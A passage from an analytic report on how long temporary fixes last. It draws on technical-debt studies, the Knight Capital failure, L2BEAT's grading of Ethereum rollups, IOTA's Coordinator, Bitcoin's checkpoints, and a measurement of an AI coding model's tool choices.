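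Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5. The model now chose GitHub Actions and Stripe every time, but other incumbents lost. Among JavaScript database tools, it chose the newer Drizzle thirteen times and Prisma once. The biggest change was that the model wrote the feature itself in 21.4% of its choices, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amplifying sells this kind of measurement to toolmakers, who have an interest in hearing that their position is at risk, but it ran the same prompts on each model. The results suggest that age alone does not protect established services, which are safest where they are hard to rebuild.

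In 53 of 163 cases of custom code, the model named a specific product that could later replace it. The model wrote sixteen caches, which keep copies of data for quick reuse, and each came with a note naming Redis, a widely used caching program. In one note, the model wrote that Redis could replace the cache "when multiple workers exist", meaning when several copies of the program run at once. In another case, the model wrote its own login system because the outside service required an account that only a human could open.

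Some of this code meets the definition of an interim component, with a successor and an exit condition. Amplifying calls each such choice a "deferred sale", which assumes that developers will act on the notes. Amplifying did not follow the projects to see whether they did, but researchers have long studied what happens to similar notes written by people.

### How long admitted stopgaps last

Programmers often leave comments in code admitting that something is unfinished or temporary, such as "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a library that somebody else maintains. Researchers call this *self-admitted technical debt*. They use software to find these comments throughout a project's history and check whether each one later disappeared. This method finds forgotten stopgaps that a list of famous examples would miss.

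Potdar and Shihab studied four large open-source projects and found that between 26.3% and 63.5% of the comments disappeared, according to *FIXME* (2022), a later study of database code. Bavota and Russo (2016) extended the work to 159 projects. They found that about 57% of the comments disappeared, and that about 63% of those were removed by the programmer who had added them, according to *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021). *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, by Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, followed five projects and also found that most removed comments were removed by the programmers who had added them.

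*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared three groups of 159 projects: software built around large language models, older machine-learning software, and software with no machine learning.

| Study | Projects | Share of comments removed | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab | 4 | 26.3–63.5% | – |
| Bavota and Russo | 159 | about 57% | – |
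| Maldonado and colleagues | 5 | 40.5–90.6%, average 74.4% | 18–172 days |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues, language-model software | 159 | 49.1% | 553 days |
| The same, machine-learning software | 159 | 53.9% | 401 days |
| The same, other software | 159 | 55.8% | 776 days |

In most studies, somewhat more than half of the comments disappear. The reported lifespans differ much more, which may be partly because the methods differ. Selvanayagam and colleagues used survival analysis, which accounts for comments still in the code when the study ends. A median that covers only removed comments leaves out the longest-lived ones, which makes stopgaps look shorter-lived than they are.

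A comment can disappear without anyone doing the promised work. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, re-examined the data from Maldonado's five projects. After removing duplicates and errors, they found that 2,243 of 3,727 comments (60%) had disappeared. The share ranged from 31% in Hadoop, which processes large datasets, to 85% in Log4j, which keeps logs.

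They then looked closely at the 1,983 removals that they could link to a particular method (a named block of code). In 292 of these, the comment was still there, but somebody had moved it, reworded it or renamed its file. Depending on the project, 20% to 50% of the real removals happened because programmers deleted the whole method or class that contained the comment. Programmers acknowledged only 8% of removals in the projects' records.

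If 60% of comments disappear, about 85% of those removals are real, and between half and four-fifths of the real ones leave the surrounding code in place, then programmers fixed roughly 26% to 41% of the original stopgaps at most. This estimate assumes that the 1,983 removals are typical of the rest. The range is still slightly high, because programmers sometimes delete the comment without changing the code. The share of stopgaps that end at all is higher, about half, because deleting the code also ends a stopgap.

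In a survey by Maldonado and colleagues, developers reported that they mostly removed comments admitting a stopgap while fixing bugs or adding features. A stopgap in code that works and needs no new features may therefore stay for years, because nobody has another reason to open the file. Leaving it there can be reasonable. Wehaibi and colleagues found no consistent link between admitted stopgaps and defects. In some projects the files with such comments had more bug fixes, and in others the files without them had more defects. They also found that later changes to the affected code were more complex.

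The 2026 comparison is less reliable than its large sample suggests. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of the detected comments by hand and found that 166 of them (44%) were not admissions of a shortcut, so the removal rates mix stopgaps with ordinary comments. The language-model projects also date only from November 2022 onwards, so their programmers have had less time to remove anything. The lower removal rate in these projects is therefore weak evidence that their programmers are worse at cleaning up.

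The study claims that programmers almost never remove the first stopgap in a file, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports removal rates for first stopgaps of 4.2% in language-model projects, 2.8% in machine-learning projects and 4.2% in the others. Such low rates would fit the idea that other code comes to depend on early shortcuts. In the third group, 9,927 files reportedly kept their first stopgap. That is 67% of the 14,805 stopgaps detected in the group, so programmers could have removed at most 33% of them, yet the reported overall removal rate is 55.8%. The two calculations must have counted files or comments differently, and until someone explains the difference, the claim that first stopgaps are nearly permanent is not safe to use.

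A more reliable finding is that in about 11% of the comments the researchers classified by hand, the programmer was waiting for someone else to update a library, as in the comment about accelerate. Such comments have unusually clear exit conditions, but the programmer cannot meet them and has to notice when someone else has.

### Switches and dormant code

Programmers also use *feature switches*, settings that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. A switch lets a company add unfinished work to its main code while hiding it from users, and it usually has no purpose once the feature is stable. In *Feature Toggles*, Rahman and colleagues (2016) followed these switches through 39 releases of Google's Chrome browser and examined a spreadsheet its developers used to track them. The switches made frequent releases easier but left the developers with extra code to maintain.

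An old switch contributed to one of the most expensive software failures in finance, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission described in a 2013 order against the stock-trading firm Knight Capital. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program that sent out its orders. In 2005, engineers moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

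In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August, orders that used the switch reached that server and started the old function, which kept sending orders to the market because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, so those started Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, the firm turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, on which it lost over $460 million.

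Power Peg was not a stopgap, because nobody had introduced it as temporary. But the case shows a weakness in the procrastination model, which treated the harm from delay as the same in every period. For nine years, the unused code apparently cost Knight almost nothing, so little reminded anyone to delete it. An operator in this position can keep putting off the removal even if the average cost of keeping the code, counting rare disasters, is high.

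### Why shared infrastructure may fare worse

Removal rates for code probably overstate how often builders remove stopgaps in shared infrastructure. In most of these projects, a programmer can change a temporary fix and all the code that relies on it in one step, which helps explain why so many people remove their own stopgaps. If the fix is a server that other organizations use, its operator has to persuade them to change their software first, or else break it. Unlike a programmer who leaves a stopgap in the code, the operator may also earn money from keeping the server. Many code stopgaps disappear when someone deletes the code around them, but operators rarely shut down a whole network for unrelated reasons.

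A default may be much harder to remove when more parties have to act. Suppose that each party has a 57% chance of doing its part, the removal rate that Bavota and Russo found, and that the parties act independently. The chance that all of them act is 0.57⁵, or about 6%, with five parties and about 0.4% with ten. These figures are too pessimistic, because real organizations copy each other and respond to the same deadlines. But they show why a common deadline, like the one that cleared the old host names out of .arpa, can achieve far more than leaving each party to act on its own.

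Some differences work in the other direction. Many of the comments in these studies record small wishes, such as an extra test or tidier code, and leaving them undone does little harm. A central server that controls people's money is much more visible, and its users, competitors and critics have reasons to keep asking when it will be removed.

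## Measurements of control over Ethereum rollups

A rollup's rules are in public code on Ethereum, so outsiders can work out who can override them. They can do this for every rollup, including failed and obscure ones, which avoids the bias toward memorable cases in lists of famous stopgaps. The record only goes back to about 2022 and covers one unusually closely watched industry.

### Buterin's milestones and L2BEAT's grades

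Buterin wrote in *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (2022) that almost all rollups launched with "temporary training wheels", usually a security council. Buterin worried that teams would rather discuss a trustless future than tell users whom they had to trust today. Teams might also put off removing the training wheels because users notice new features more readily than better guarantees. The milestones gave teams a visible goal but set no dates, because Buterin wanted the training wheels to come off only when a rollup was ready.

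A long upgrade delay protects users from harmful upgrades, but it also holds up urgent fixes. One participant asked what would happen if a rollup with such a delay had to fix a dangerous flaw within days. The answer in the thread was "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take."

L2BEAT turned the milestones into a grading system in June 2023 and has revised it several times. Its rules distinguish two kinds of rollup. On an *optimistic* rollup, a result stands unless somebody proves it wrong within a set period, typically about a week. On a *ZK* rollup, each result comes with a mathematical proof that Ethereum checks before accepting it. The rules also refer to an *exit window*, which is the notice that users get before an upgrade takes effect, so that they can withdraw their money first. The main requirements in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* are:

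| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge a result on an optimistic rollup | At least five outsiders | At least five outsiders | Anyone |
| Security council | No requirement | At least eight members, of whom 75% must agree | May act only on errors that show up on the blockchain |
| Exit window | No requirement | 7 days, unless the council itself makes the upgrade | 30 days, except for bugs detected on the blockchain |
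| Number of sequencers | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

At stage 1, permanently blocking a withdrawal or forcing through a false one should require control of at least three quarters of the council, unless there is a bug.

No stage requires more than one sequencer, so a rollup can earn the highest grade while one company decides the order of every transaction. Buterin's original milestones did not require more than one either, but even at stage 0 he wanted users to be able to withdraw without the operator's cooperation. A sequencer has much less power over users who can get around it. L2BEAT's *Rollup maturity ranking proposal* raised the concern that any such ranking is linear, and gave a rollup with a fully decentralized sequencer as an example of a design that is hard to place on one scale.

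A high grade also does not guarantee safety. L2BEAT warns that a team could easily launch a stage 2 rollup with an experimental proof system and code that nobody has properly audited.

### How many rollups have moved up

In the 2022 thread, a member of L2BEAT's team gave a first rough grading that put Fuel v1 at stage 2, Arbitrum at stage 1, and Optimism, which had no working proof system, at stage 0.

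By late 2024 there were around 50 rollups and 70 similar networks that stored their data outside Ethereum, according to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*. Together they held more than $50 billion. Most had no proof system, so users had to trust the people who held the keys. Only six had a security council that met L2BEAT's standard.

In June 2025, L2BEAT stopped classing networks as rollups unless they had a proof system. Of the 136 projects it reviewed, 26 kept their rollup status. By August, eight had reached stage 1: Arbitrum One, Starknet, Base, OP Mainnet, Unichain, Scroll, Ink and Kinto.

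Those eight are 6% of the 136 projects that L2BEAT reviewed, or 31% of the ones that kept their status. The lower figure includes networks that may never have intended to give up control, while the higher one leaves out every project that failed to build a proof system, including many of the worst cases. The share of builders who replace controls they call temporary is probably between the two, but nobody has checked which of the 136 projects promised to do so.

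*Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* (Seidl, 27 May 2026) gives a later count. Seidl's company, growthepie, put five of 25 networks in its top group: Arbitrum One, Base, Ink, OP Mainnet and Starknet. All five were among the eight at stage 1 in 2025. growthepie uses its own scale, which also gives credit for age and size, so its count does not show that the other three fell back. Of those three, Unichain and Scroll are in growthepie's lowest group, and Kinto is no longer at stage 1 by L2BEAT's own account. Seidl also writes that very few networks have reached stage 2. growthepie has taken grants from Optimism, whose main network is in the top group, though L2BEAT had graded that network similarly.

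A rollup can operate without override powers. L2BEAT's *Stages update proposal* describes one, Facet Bluebird, whose core contracts and proof system nobody can change. However, one of the two contracts that hold users' tokens still depends on a single ordinary account.

The 2025 results are some evidence that deadlines set by outsiders work. L2BEAT set a six-month deadline for meeting its stricter stage 1 rules, and six of the eight rollups upgraded to meet them. There was no comparison group, so some might have upgraded anyway, but progress was faster than in the previous two years.

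Some teams met the rules by giving the council more to do. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, a proposal from late 2025, describes how Starknet qualified. An ordinary account, which did all the work in practice, could submit results, and so could any three of the council's twelve members. In theory, the system would stop only if the main operator failed and ten council members refused to help. But the council would have needed a lot of equipment to produce Starknet's proofs, and nobody had specified how a user blocked by the operator should contact the council. Kinto had similarly relied on council members to challenge false results.

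L2BEAT reported that more projects were using such arrangements and noted "a declining interest in hardening proof systems". It proposed that stage 1 guarantees should hold even if a project's security council never acts again. Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet and Ink already met that test. At the others, the grading rules had given builders a reason to use the council in place of part of the proof system. This comes close to replacing centralized control in name only, because the guarantee still depends on a small group of people.

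L2BEAT has kept changing its criteria. In 2025 it moved the requirement for five outside challengers from stage 1 to stage 0. L2BEAT's *Methodology & Framework*, an index of its discussions, lists an April 2026 update that cuts the minimum challenge period from seven days to five. Grades from different years are therefore not strictly comparable, and a rollup can lose or gain a stage without changing any code.

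### What operators can still do

Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, looked at particular powers instead of overall grades. They took L2BEAT's data on 129 projects from July 2025 and counted how many had each of five weaknesses:

| Weakness | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can upgrade the code instantly, with no exit window | 111 | 86.0% |
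| Only approved parties can post results to Ethereum, so withdrawals freeze if they fail | 65 | 50.4% |
| Some of the necessary data is not on the blockchain | 35 | 27.1% |
| Nothing checks whether results are correct | 32 | 24.8% |
| Users cannot get a transaction included if the sequencer is down or ignoring them | 17 | 13.2% |

The paper also covers 32 incidents between June 2022 and August 2025. In 19 of them, the sequencer stopped or slowed down. Another six involved withdrawals or the contracts that move money between networks, four were security problems, and three involved censorship or a failure of the mechanism for bypassing the sequencer.

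Instant upgrades are the most common weakness but hardly appear in the list of incidents. Ishmaev and colleagues treat them as a danger that would become visible only when somebody misused an upgrade or made a bad mistake. That is reasonable, but the record would look the same if most operators were trustworthy. Three years with few abuses are weak evidence either way, because a single malicious upgrade could cost users more than all the outages combined.

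The study has several limits, most of which Ishmaev and colleagues acknowledge. It is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether operators are giving up these powers. Its sample includes L2BEAT's category "Other", which holds networks with weaker protections. It also counts a tiny network the same as Base, so the 86% is a share of projects, not of users or money. Stage 1 projects can also lack an exit window, since their councils may upgrade without notice, so the figure does not measure the share of projects that a single company can change at will.

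The list of incidents is also rough. Its two entries for Base on 5 September 2023 come from different sources and may describe the same outage. The low figure for the last weakness in the table may be an underestimate. Ishmaev and colleagues point out that a route around the sequencer can exist in the code and still be impractical for an ordinary user.

Blockchains as a whole have not moved steadily toward central control. Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, followed seven of them, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, over more than 15 years. They measured how evenly participants shared the work of producing blocks, writing software and handling trades. They used Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each participant's share. It is 0 if one participant does everything, 2 if four share the work equally, and about 3.3 if ten do.

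Most parts of these systems became more decentralized over time, but there were reversals. Bitcoin block production has become more concentrated since late 2021. Software development has become more concentrated since mid-2020 for Bitcoin and since 2022 for the other blockchains.

Ju and colleagues did not study rollups, and applying their method to them would require care. It counts separate participants without checking whether one person controls several, so ten machines belonging to one company could score 3.3 instead of 0. Something similar may have happened on BNB and Ronin, where a central authority chooses who may produce blocks. Their scores rose in sudden steps, which Ju and colleagues attribute to central decisions to admit more participants. Those additions can still be useful, but they don't end the authority's control. Separate machines can also fail together, as in March 2022,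 when hackers took over five of Ronin's block producers through a single vulnerability and stole more than $625 million.

### Why one company usually runs the sequencer

*Empirical Analysis of TEE-Enabled Rollup Designs* (Bărbieru, Libert and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a single organization still runs the sequencer in most rollups. Rollup teams and their critics give four main explanations: unfinished proof systems, revenue, speed and regulation.

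Unfinished proofs are a good reason to keep a security council. When OP Mainnet fell back on trusted parties in 2024, for example, only its foundation could propose results, and L2BEAT relied on the council to reverse any false ones. But better proofs would not replace the sequencer, because a proof system checks whether the results follow from the transactions and will accept the same transactions in many different orders. Starknet's team wrote in the 2022 thread that it had used proofs for every update from the beginning, yet it still planned to decentralize its operators last.

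Revenue is a stronger explanation, at least for the largest rollups. Base collected $75.4 million from its sequencer in 2025, and 62% of all fees in the sector, according to Eclibra's *Экономика L2 в 2026* (2026), a Russian-language article on rollup finances. The article, a secondary source whose figures need some caution, puts Arbitrum's income at $35–45 million. If the 62% refers to the same kind of income, the whole sector earned about $122 million, which leaves roughly $1–11 million for all the other rollups. Most operators therefore earn very little from their sequencers but still run them alone. Perhaps they hope to earn more later, but revenue alone cannot explain the general pattern.

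Base met L2BEAT's stricter rules on who can override results, but a single operator kept control of the sequencer, which brings in the fees. The model of a paid operator predicts this outcome. However, outside pressure would produce the same outcome, because L2BEAT grades control over results but not control over the sequencer. A rollup grade that required several sequencers would help separate the two explanations.

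Who receives the sequencer revenue also matters. L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026) reports that Optimism's goes into a common treasury of about 19,300 ether, Ethereum's currency, which token holders oversee. Metis, another rollup, chose to share sequencer revenue with the people who run its machines. In the 2022 thread, its co-founder, Kevin Liu, presented this as a way to align their interests. Liu was promoting the project and gave no results, but sharing revenue addresses the right obstacle by giving more people a reason to want the change.

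Starknet said it delayed decentralization because its team found it easier to add functions and improve performance while the operators were central. This is a good argument for the early years, and it implies that the sequencer should open to other operators once the system is fast enough. Several independent sequencers do have to agree on the order of transactions, which takes time. Bărbieru and colleagues tested a less ambitious change, in which one operator still runs the sequencer, but inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that lets outsiders check which code is running. The operator therefore cannot secretly change the rules for ordering transactions.

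In one experiment, a copy of Optimism's software received between 30 and 270 transactions a second, compared with the 20 to 30 that Optimism handles on an average day. The protected hardware made almost no difference to how long a transaction waited, though it raised processor use by about 17–25%. The test machines were all on one server, so the experiment provides little evidence about delays between distant computers. The results suggest that operators could accept a check on how they order transactions without becoming noticeably slower. Users would then have to trust the maker of the processor, and an operator could still switch the machine off.

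Some rollups have already separated block building from the sequencer's other work, mainly for speed. Each uses only one builder, and Bărbieru and colleagues conclude that this essentially moves the risk of censorship from the sequencer to the builder. This shouldn't count as decentralization, because users are no better able to get past a hostile operator.

Regulation explains central control in a different group of networks, because banks and brokers may want a known company to be able to block a customer or reverse a mistake. L2BEAT's July 2026 update describes Cari Network, a private network for banks with more than 30 participating institutions, and Robinhood Chain, which Robinhood launched after first offering its stock tokens on Arbitrum One. Keeping control of these networks breaks a promise only if their owners had promised to give it up.

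### Whether the freedom to leave is enough

The case for keeping one sequencer is reasonable. If the proof system works, the sequencer cannot invent transactions or take users' money. At worst, it can delay, ignore or reorder transactions. Users whose transactions are ignored can send them through Ethereum instead, and can withdraw if the service stays bad. A single sequencer is also fast and confirms transactions almost immediately. On this view, competition between rollups will discipline the operator, and sharing the job among several companies would add expense for little benefit.

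The argument depends on users being able to leave a rollup, but many exits do not work. Most of the projects that Ishmaev and colleagues examined gave no notice of upgrades. *Beyond Stage 2*, an essay on Ethereum's developer forum, says that even a stage 2 rollup is allowed to censor its users or shut down if it gives them 30 days to leave. It says this window protects users only in theory.

Thirty days should be long enough for users who know they need to leave. If each withdrawal took one Ethereum transaction and Ethereum could process ten of them a second, a million users could leave in about 28 hours. The harder problem is that many users will not hear about an upgrade or understand what it changes. A business built on a rollup is in a worse position, because it can withdraw its own money but cannot make its customers follow it elsewhere. This is the lock-in that Arthur described, and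 it weakens the threat of leaving even when the withdrawal function works.

Withdrawals from some rollups also took several days at the time of the 2025 reclassification. Bankless reported that impatient users turned to outside services that move money faster but require users to trust an intermediary again. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)*, which proposes a different way to measure rollups, makes the related criticism that current measures emphasize theoretical security and leave out how people use these networks.

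For some transactions, even an hour is too long. A lending service may sell a borrower's collateral within seconds of a price fall, so a borrower who has to add money through Ethereum can easily be too late. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, posted on Starknet's forum, used this argument to propose that stage 2 should require several sequencers as well as a guaranteed way around them. Today's stage 2 requirements would move to a new stage 3. The proposal would also have kept the stage 1 rules as they were, which suited Starknet because L2BEAT's stricter version threatened its grade, but the point about borrowers is still correct.

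Outages give a rough idea of the harm from relying on a single sequencer. Base's sequencer stopped in September 2023 and again on 5 August 2025, the second time for 33 minutes, or about 0.006% of a year. Most people who wanted to send a payment could wait, but a trader who needed to close a position during those minutes might have lost a lot of money.

The operator's direct loss was probably small. If Base earned its $75.4 million in 2025 evenly through the year, it would have lost about $4,700 in 33 minutes. The true loss was probably higher, because outages may happen at busier times and can damage a company's reputation. Even so, lost fees alone give the operator little reason to pay for a second, independent sequencer.

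More sequencers would not prevent every outage, since machines that run the same faulty code can fail together. A central operator can also stop a network deliberately to limit damage, as Linea's did in June 2024 after an attack on Velocore, an exchange running on Linea. Ishmaev and colleagues discuss two possible replacements for a central sequencer, which are letting Ethereum's own block producers order a rollup's transactions and having several rollups share a separate network of sequencers. They note that both add dependencies, so a builder may reasonably wait for more experience with them.

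### Whether stage 1 has become the destination

On 3 February 2026, Buterin wrote that rollups' progress to stage 2 had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected". *Vitalik Reframes Ethereum’s L2 Narrative* (Peaster, 2026) reports that he no longer wanted to treat all rollups as extensions of Ethereum with the same guarantees. He thought they should form a spectrum, from networks that Ethereum fully secures to ones with looser ties, and compete by offering something Ethereum lacks. Ethereum was also increasing its own capacity, so it depended less on rollups to handle its traffic.

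Buterin mentioned one project that might never go beyond stage 1 because "their customers' regulatory needs require them to have ultimate control" (quoted by the crypto exchange MEXC). He accepted that this might be right for those customers, but he thought a fast network that connects to Ethereum through a small group of signers was not helping Ethereum to grow.

The following month the Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, published its own list of what rollups can offer. The list included special arrangements for ordering transactions and designs that help businesses comply with regulations. The Foundation presented these as reasons to build a rollup, whereas in 2022 they would have sounded like reasons to delay decentralization. It still listed maximum decentralization among the benefits of connecting to Ethereum.

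There are also practical signs of permanence. In July 2026, Optimism's token holders approved 5.04 million OP tokens to pay its security council until June 2027, or 30,000 a month for each of its 14 members. They also voted to abolish three other councils because the overhead was not worth the benefit. Arbitrum's token holders gave preliminary approval to lengthen its council members' terms from one year to two. A council needs pay and experienced members however long it will last, so these votes don't break a promise, but the people responsible are planning for the councils to remain for at least another year or two.

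Buterin doesn't run these rollups and cannot withdraw their teams' promises, so it would be too strong to say that he has made temporary controls permanent. The project with regulated customers has come closest to redefining its council as permanent, and Buterin wrote only that it might never go further. Whether most of the others will keep their councils permanently is still undecided, and they have no deadline. Buterin also supports a change that would let Ethereum itself check rollups' proofs. Rollups could then do without a security council, which is a reason to think that the original aim survives.

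Buterin's model of council and proof failures suggests that staying at stage 1 may be the safest choice for now. That argument applies to a team that is waiting for better proofs, and outsiders can check whether the team is still working on them and what evidence would persuade it to move to stage 2. A team that keeps its council because customers require someone in charge has no similar condition for moving, since it would have the same reason to keep the council even if the proof system were perfect.

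## Case histories from blockchains

Most rollup councils are too new to know how they will end, but three other blockchain stopgaps have longer histories. IOTA's Coordinator and Bitcoin's checkpoints are gone. Ethereum's relays still handle most of its blocks, more than two years after their designers expected to replace them.

### IOTA's Coordinator

IOTA is a public ledger that dates from 2015. For its first decade, each transaction pointed to earlier ones, forming a web called the Tangle that recorded who owned what. Senders did a little computing work for each transaction, which protected the ledger only while honest users had more computing power than any attacker. An attacker with more could spend the same coins twice. In the early years, IOTA had too few users for this protection to be reliable.

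The IOTA Foundation, the non-profit that develops the network, therefore ran a program called the Coordinator, which worked as follows:

1. At intervals, the Coordinator issued a signed transaction called a milestone.
2. The other computers on the network checked it, and rejected it if it contradicted an earlier milestone or included a double spend.
3. A transaction counted as confirmed only if a milestone pointed to it, either directly or through a chain of other transactions.

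The foundation could not take anyone's coins or rewrite old entries this way, and it argued that IOTA was "in that sense" already decentralized. But if the milestones left out a user's transactions, that user could not spend anything. The operator of a rollup's sequencer has a similar power, but rollup users can often bypass the sequencer, while IOTA's users could not bypass the milestones.

The foundation itself gave four reasons for not keeping the Coordinator forever. The Coordinator could, in theory, favour some transactions over others. It could freeze funds by ignoring any transaction that spent them. If it failed or an attacker took it over, all confirmations would stop. It also limited how many transactions the network could handle. The foundation would remove the Coordinator once its research team was "satisfied" that it understood the Tangle well enough to run it without one. This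 left the decision to the foundation, which operated the Coordinator, with no date and no test that an outsider could check.

In 2019 the IOTA Foundation called removing the Coordinator the "number one priority" of its research and development teams. The teams would finish the research, build a test network, and then move everyone's balances to it. The foundation expected the hardest question to be when to trust new software with the entire value of IOTA. A new project can make mistakes while little money is at stake, but IOTA already held a lot. The foundation planned to pay people to attack the test network, partly with test coins that a successful thief could exchange for real ones.

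In 2021, IOTA began prioritizing smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger and can hold money. *IOTA Rebased*, the IOTA Foundation's 2024 proposal that finally led to the Coordinator's removal, says this was because decentralization "does not automatically enable adoption", whereas programmability does.

In 2023 a committee of ten validators took over issuing milestones. According to the IOTA Foundation's *A Leap Towards Decentralization and Enhanced Uptime on IOTA*, the foundation ran five of them and outside organizations ran the other five. Seven had to be active for the network to process transactions. The foundation could no longer confirm transactions alone, but it could still stop the whole network by switching off its five validators. The announcement's claim that the committee ensured resistance to censorship was therefore too strong.

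The foundation said it didn't plan to add members to the committee because the committee was "only a temporary measure". The promise of a better successor had become a reason not to make the stopgap more independent. The 2023 change replaced one interim component with another, and the old operator kept a veto. It was still an improvement, because one broken machine no longer halted the network.

The promised successor, IOTA 2.0, reached a working public test network in April 2024, after more than 65 research publications and a complete rewrite of the software. It had no Coordinator, no leader and no fees for token holders. The foundation then decided not to launch it. Its engineers had concluded that adding smart contracts to IOTA 2.0 would take several years and force users through two disruptive upgrades. They proposed a different network, IOTA Rebased, which took its smart contracts and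 much of its design from another blockchain, Sui.

Token holders voted on the proposal in December 2024. They could approve Rebased or keep the existing network and let the foundation decide what to do next. The ballot did not include IOTA 2.0, the successor the foundation had promised for years.

Rebased went live in May 2025. The IOTA Foundation's *IOTA 2025* says that Rebased removed the Coordinator, and describes a network with up to 100 elected validators. The 2024 proposal had said that the committee "effectively replaced" the Coordinator in 2023, so the foundation has given two dates for the same removal. The later date is more convincing, because the foundation kept its reserved seats until then. How much influence the foundation still has depends on who holds the tokens, since token holders elect the validators.

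The timing suggests that the Coordinator's removal was largely a by-product of the move to smart contracts. If removal had still been the first priority in April 2024, the obvious next step would have been to test IOTA 2.0 further and launch it. Instead, the foundation waited for an upgrade that its business partners wanted for other reasons. The old promise to remove the Coordinator probably mattered too, since full decentralization was one of the proposal's main selling points. It may have influenced the foundation's choice of design, though the timing depended on demand for smart contracts.

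The case also supports the advice to promise a modest successor. IOTA 2.0 took about five years from the 2019 pledge to reach a full test network. The less ambitious Rebased, which uses elected validators and charges small fees, went live about three years after the foundation first set up a team to study smart contracts on its main ledger. The research for IOTA 2.0 was hard, while Rebased could borrow a design that another project had already tested. O'Donoghue and Rabin attribute such delays to people repeatedly putting off unpleasant work, which doesn't fit a foundation that published 65 papers.

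The Coordinator belongs under "removed late" because the foundation had a working alternative for about a year and did not use it. The foundation never set a removal date, so the judgment depends on that delay.

### Bitcoin's checkpoints and alert key

Bitcoin's developers wrote the numbers and digital fingerprints of certain blocks, called checkpoints, into the software. Once a computer running Bitcoin Core, the most widely used version of the software, had passed a checkpoint, it rejected any transaction history that branched off before that block. The developers thus decided part of the official history, which users are supposed to work out from the rules alone.

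Bitcoin depended much less on checkpoints than IOTA did on the Coordinator, because checkpoints locked in only old blocks and were not needed for new transactions. When the developers stopped adding checkpoints in 2014, the network kept running as usual.

Checkpoints may or may not meet this report's definition of an interim component, because the written plans to remove them came from later developers. Old discussions collected under marcofleon (2025), in *consensus*, the proposal that removed them, show that checkpoints were first used to deal with a bug that slowed transaction checking. Developers fixed the bug long ago, but by then checkpoints had a second use, much as .arpa had come to be used for reverse lookup.

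The second purpose of checkpoints was to stop a particular attack on new computers joining the network. Each block has a header, a short summary with proof that someone did the computing work to produce it. The work required was tiny in Bitcoin's first years, so an attacker could easily make a huge number of false headers that branched off from that period. A new computer that stored them all would run out of memory. With checkpoints, it could refuse such branches once it had passed the last checkpoint.

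This protection weakened every year after 2014. One reviewer pointed out that the cost of getting around the last checkpoint, at block 295,000, was shrinking relative to the cost of producing a new block. The developers could either keep adding checkpoints, which would give them more say over the official history, or find another defence.

The developers released another defence in version 24. A computer now checks how much work a chain of headers represents before storing them permanently, and discards the chain if the total is too low. The developers still choose the minimum, but they no longer pick a particular history, because any valid chain that reaches the minimum is acceptable.

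In July 2022, *consensus* (sdaftuar, 2022) proposed deleting the checkpoints once the new defence was in place. Reviewers agreed in principle but wanted to give people time to look for attacks that only the checkpoints prevented. One did not want to see the headline "Bitcoin Core brings back checkpoints". In September 2023, sdaftuar advised waiting for further tests, because a later bug in the new defence could let through headers that took little computation to produce, and the checkpoints would at least make the bug harder to exploit. The proposal closed in March 2024 with the tests still unfinished.

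Marcofleon tried again in January 2025. By then the tests existed, including fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random input to find errors. Another developer downloaded the chain up to block 884,000 with and without the checkpoints, and each download took about eight and a half hours. On 14 March the team accepted the change, which deleted 738 lines of code and added 13.

Provoost then told the wider developer community about the removal in *Removing checkpoints in Bitcoin Core v30* (2025) and asked anyone who knew of another attack to report it, so that the team could reverse the change. Version 30 came out later that year without checkpoints.

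If we use the exit condition sdaftuar set in 2023, the developers removed the checkpoints on schedule. The removal fits the prediction that a stopgap should go fairly soon after its replacement has a good record. Reviewers counted about two and a half years of testing for the replacement, nobody earned money from the checkpoints, and no other software depended on them.

The eight years before the first proposal are harder to excuse. Developers had already written that removing checkpoints would need "some design and development", and a 2019 paper proposed a way to do it. Checkpoints did little visible harm, so developers had little pressure to start, and the procrastination model predicts delay under those conditions.

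Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, also built an alert system that let whoever held a secret key send a signed warning to every computer on the network. The IOTA Foundation described it as "basically a way for Satoshi to shut down the network". The foundation was defending its own Coordinator at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the comparison. Bitcoin's developers have since retired the key.

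### Why Ethereum's validators needed relays

On Ethereum, computers called validators take turns proposing blocks, one every 12 seconds. Whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a block can make extra money, for example by buying something just before a large order pushes up its price. Ethereum developers call this income *MEV*, for maximal extractable value. Collecting it takes skill and fast computers, so large validators could team up with trading firms and earn much more than small ones. The solution was to let every validator sell the job of filling its block to a specialist called a builder.

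The builder and the validator have to trust each other in this sale. If the builder shows its block to the validator first, the validator can copy the profitable trades and keep the money. If the validator signs the block without seeing it, the builder may have lied about the price or may never publish the contents. In the discussion under thegostep's *MEV-Boost*, the original design, one participant noted that a single theft could earn a small validator more than a year of normal rewards. Builders would therefore have sold only to large, well-known validators, the outcome the designers wanted to avoid.

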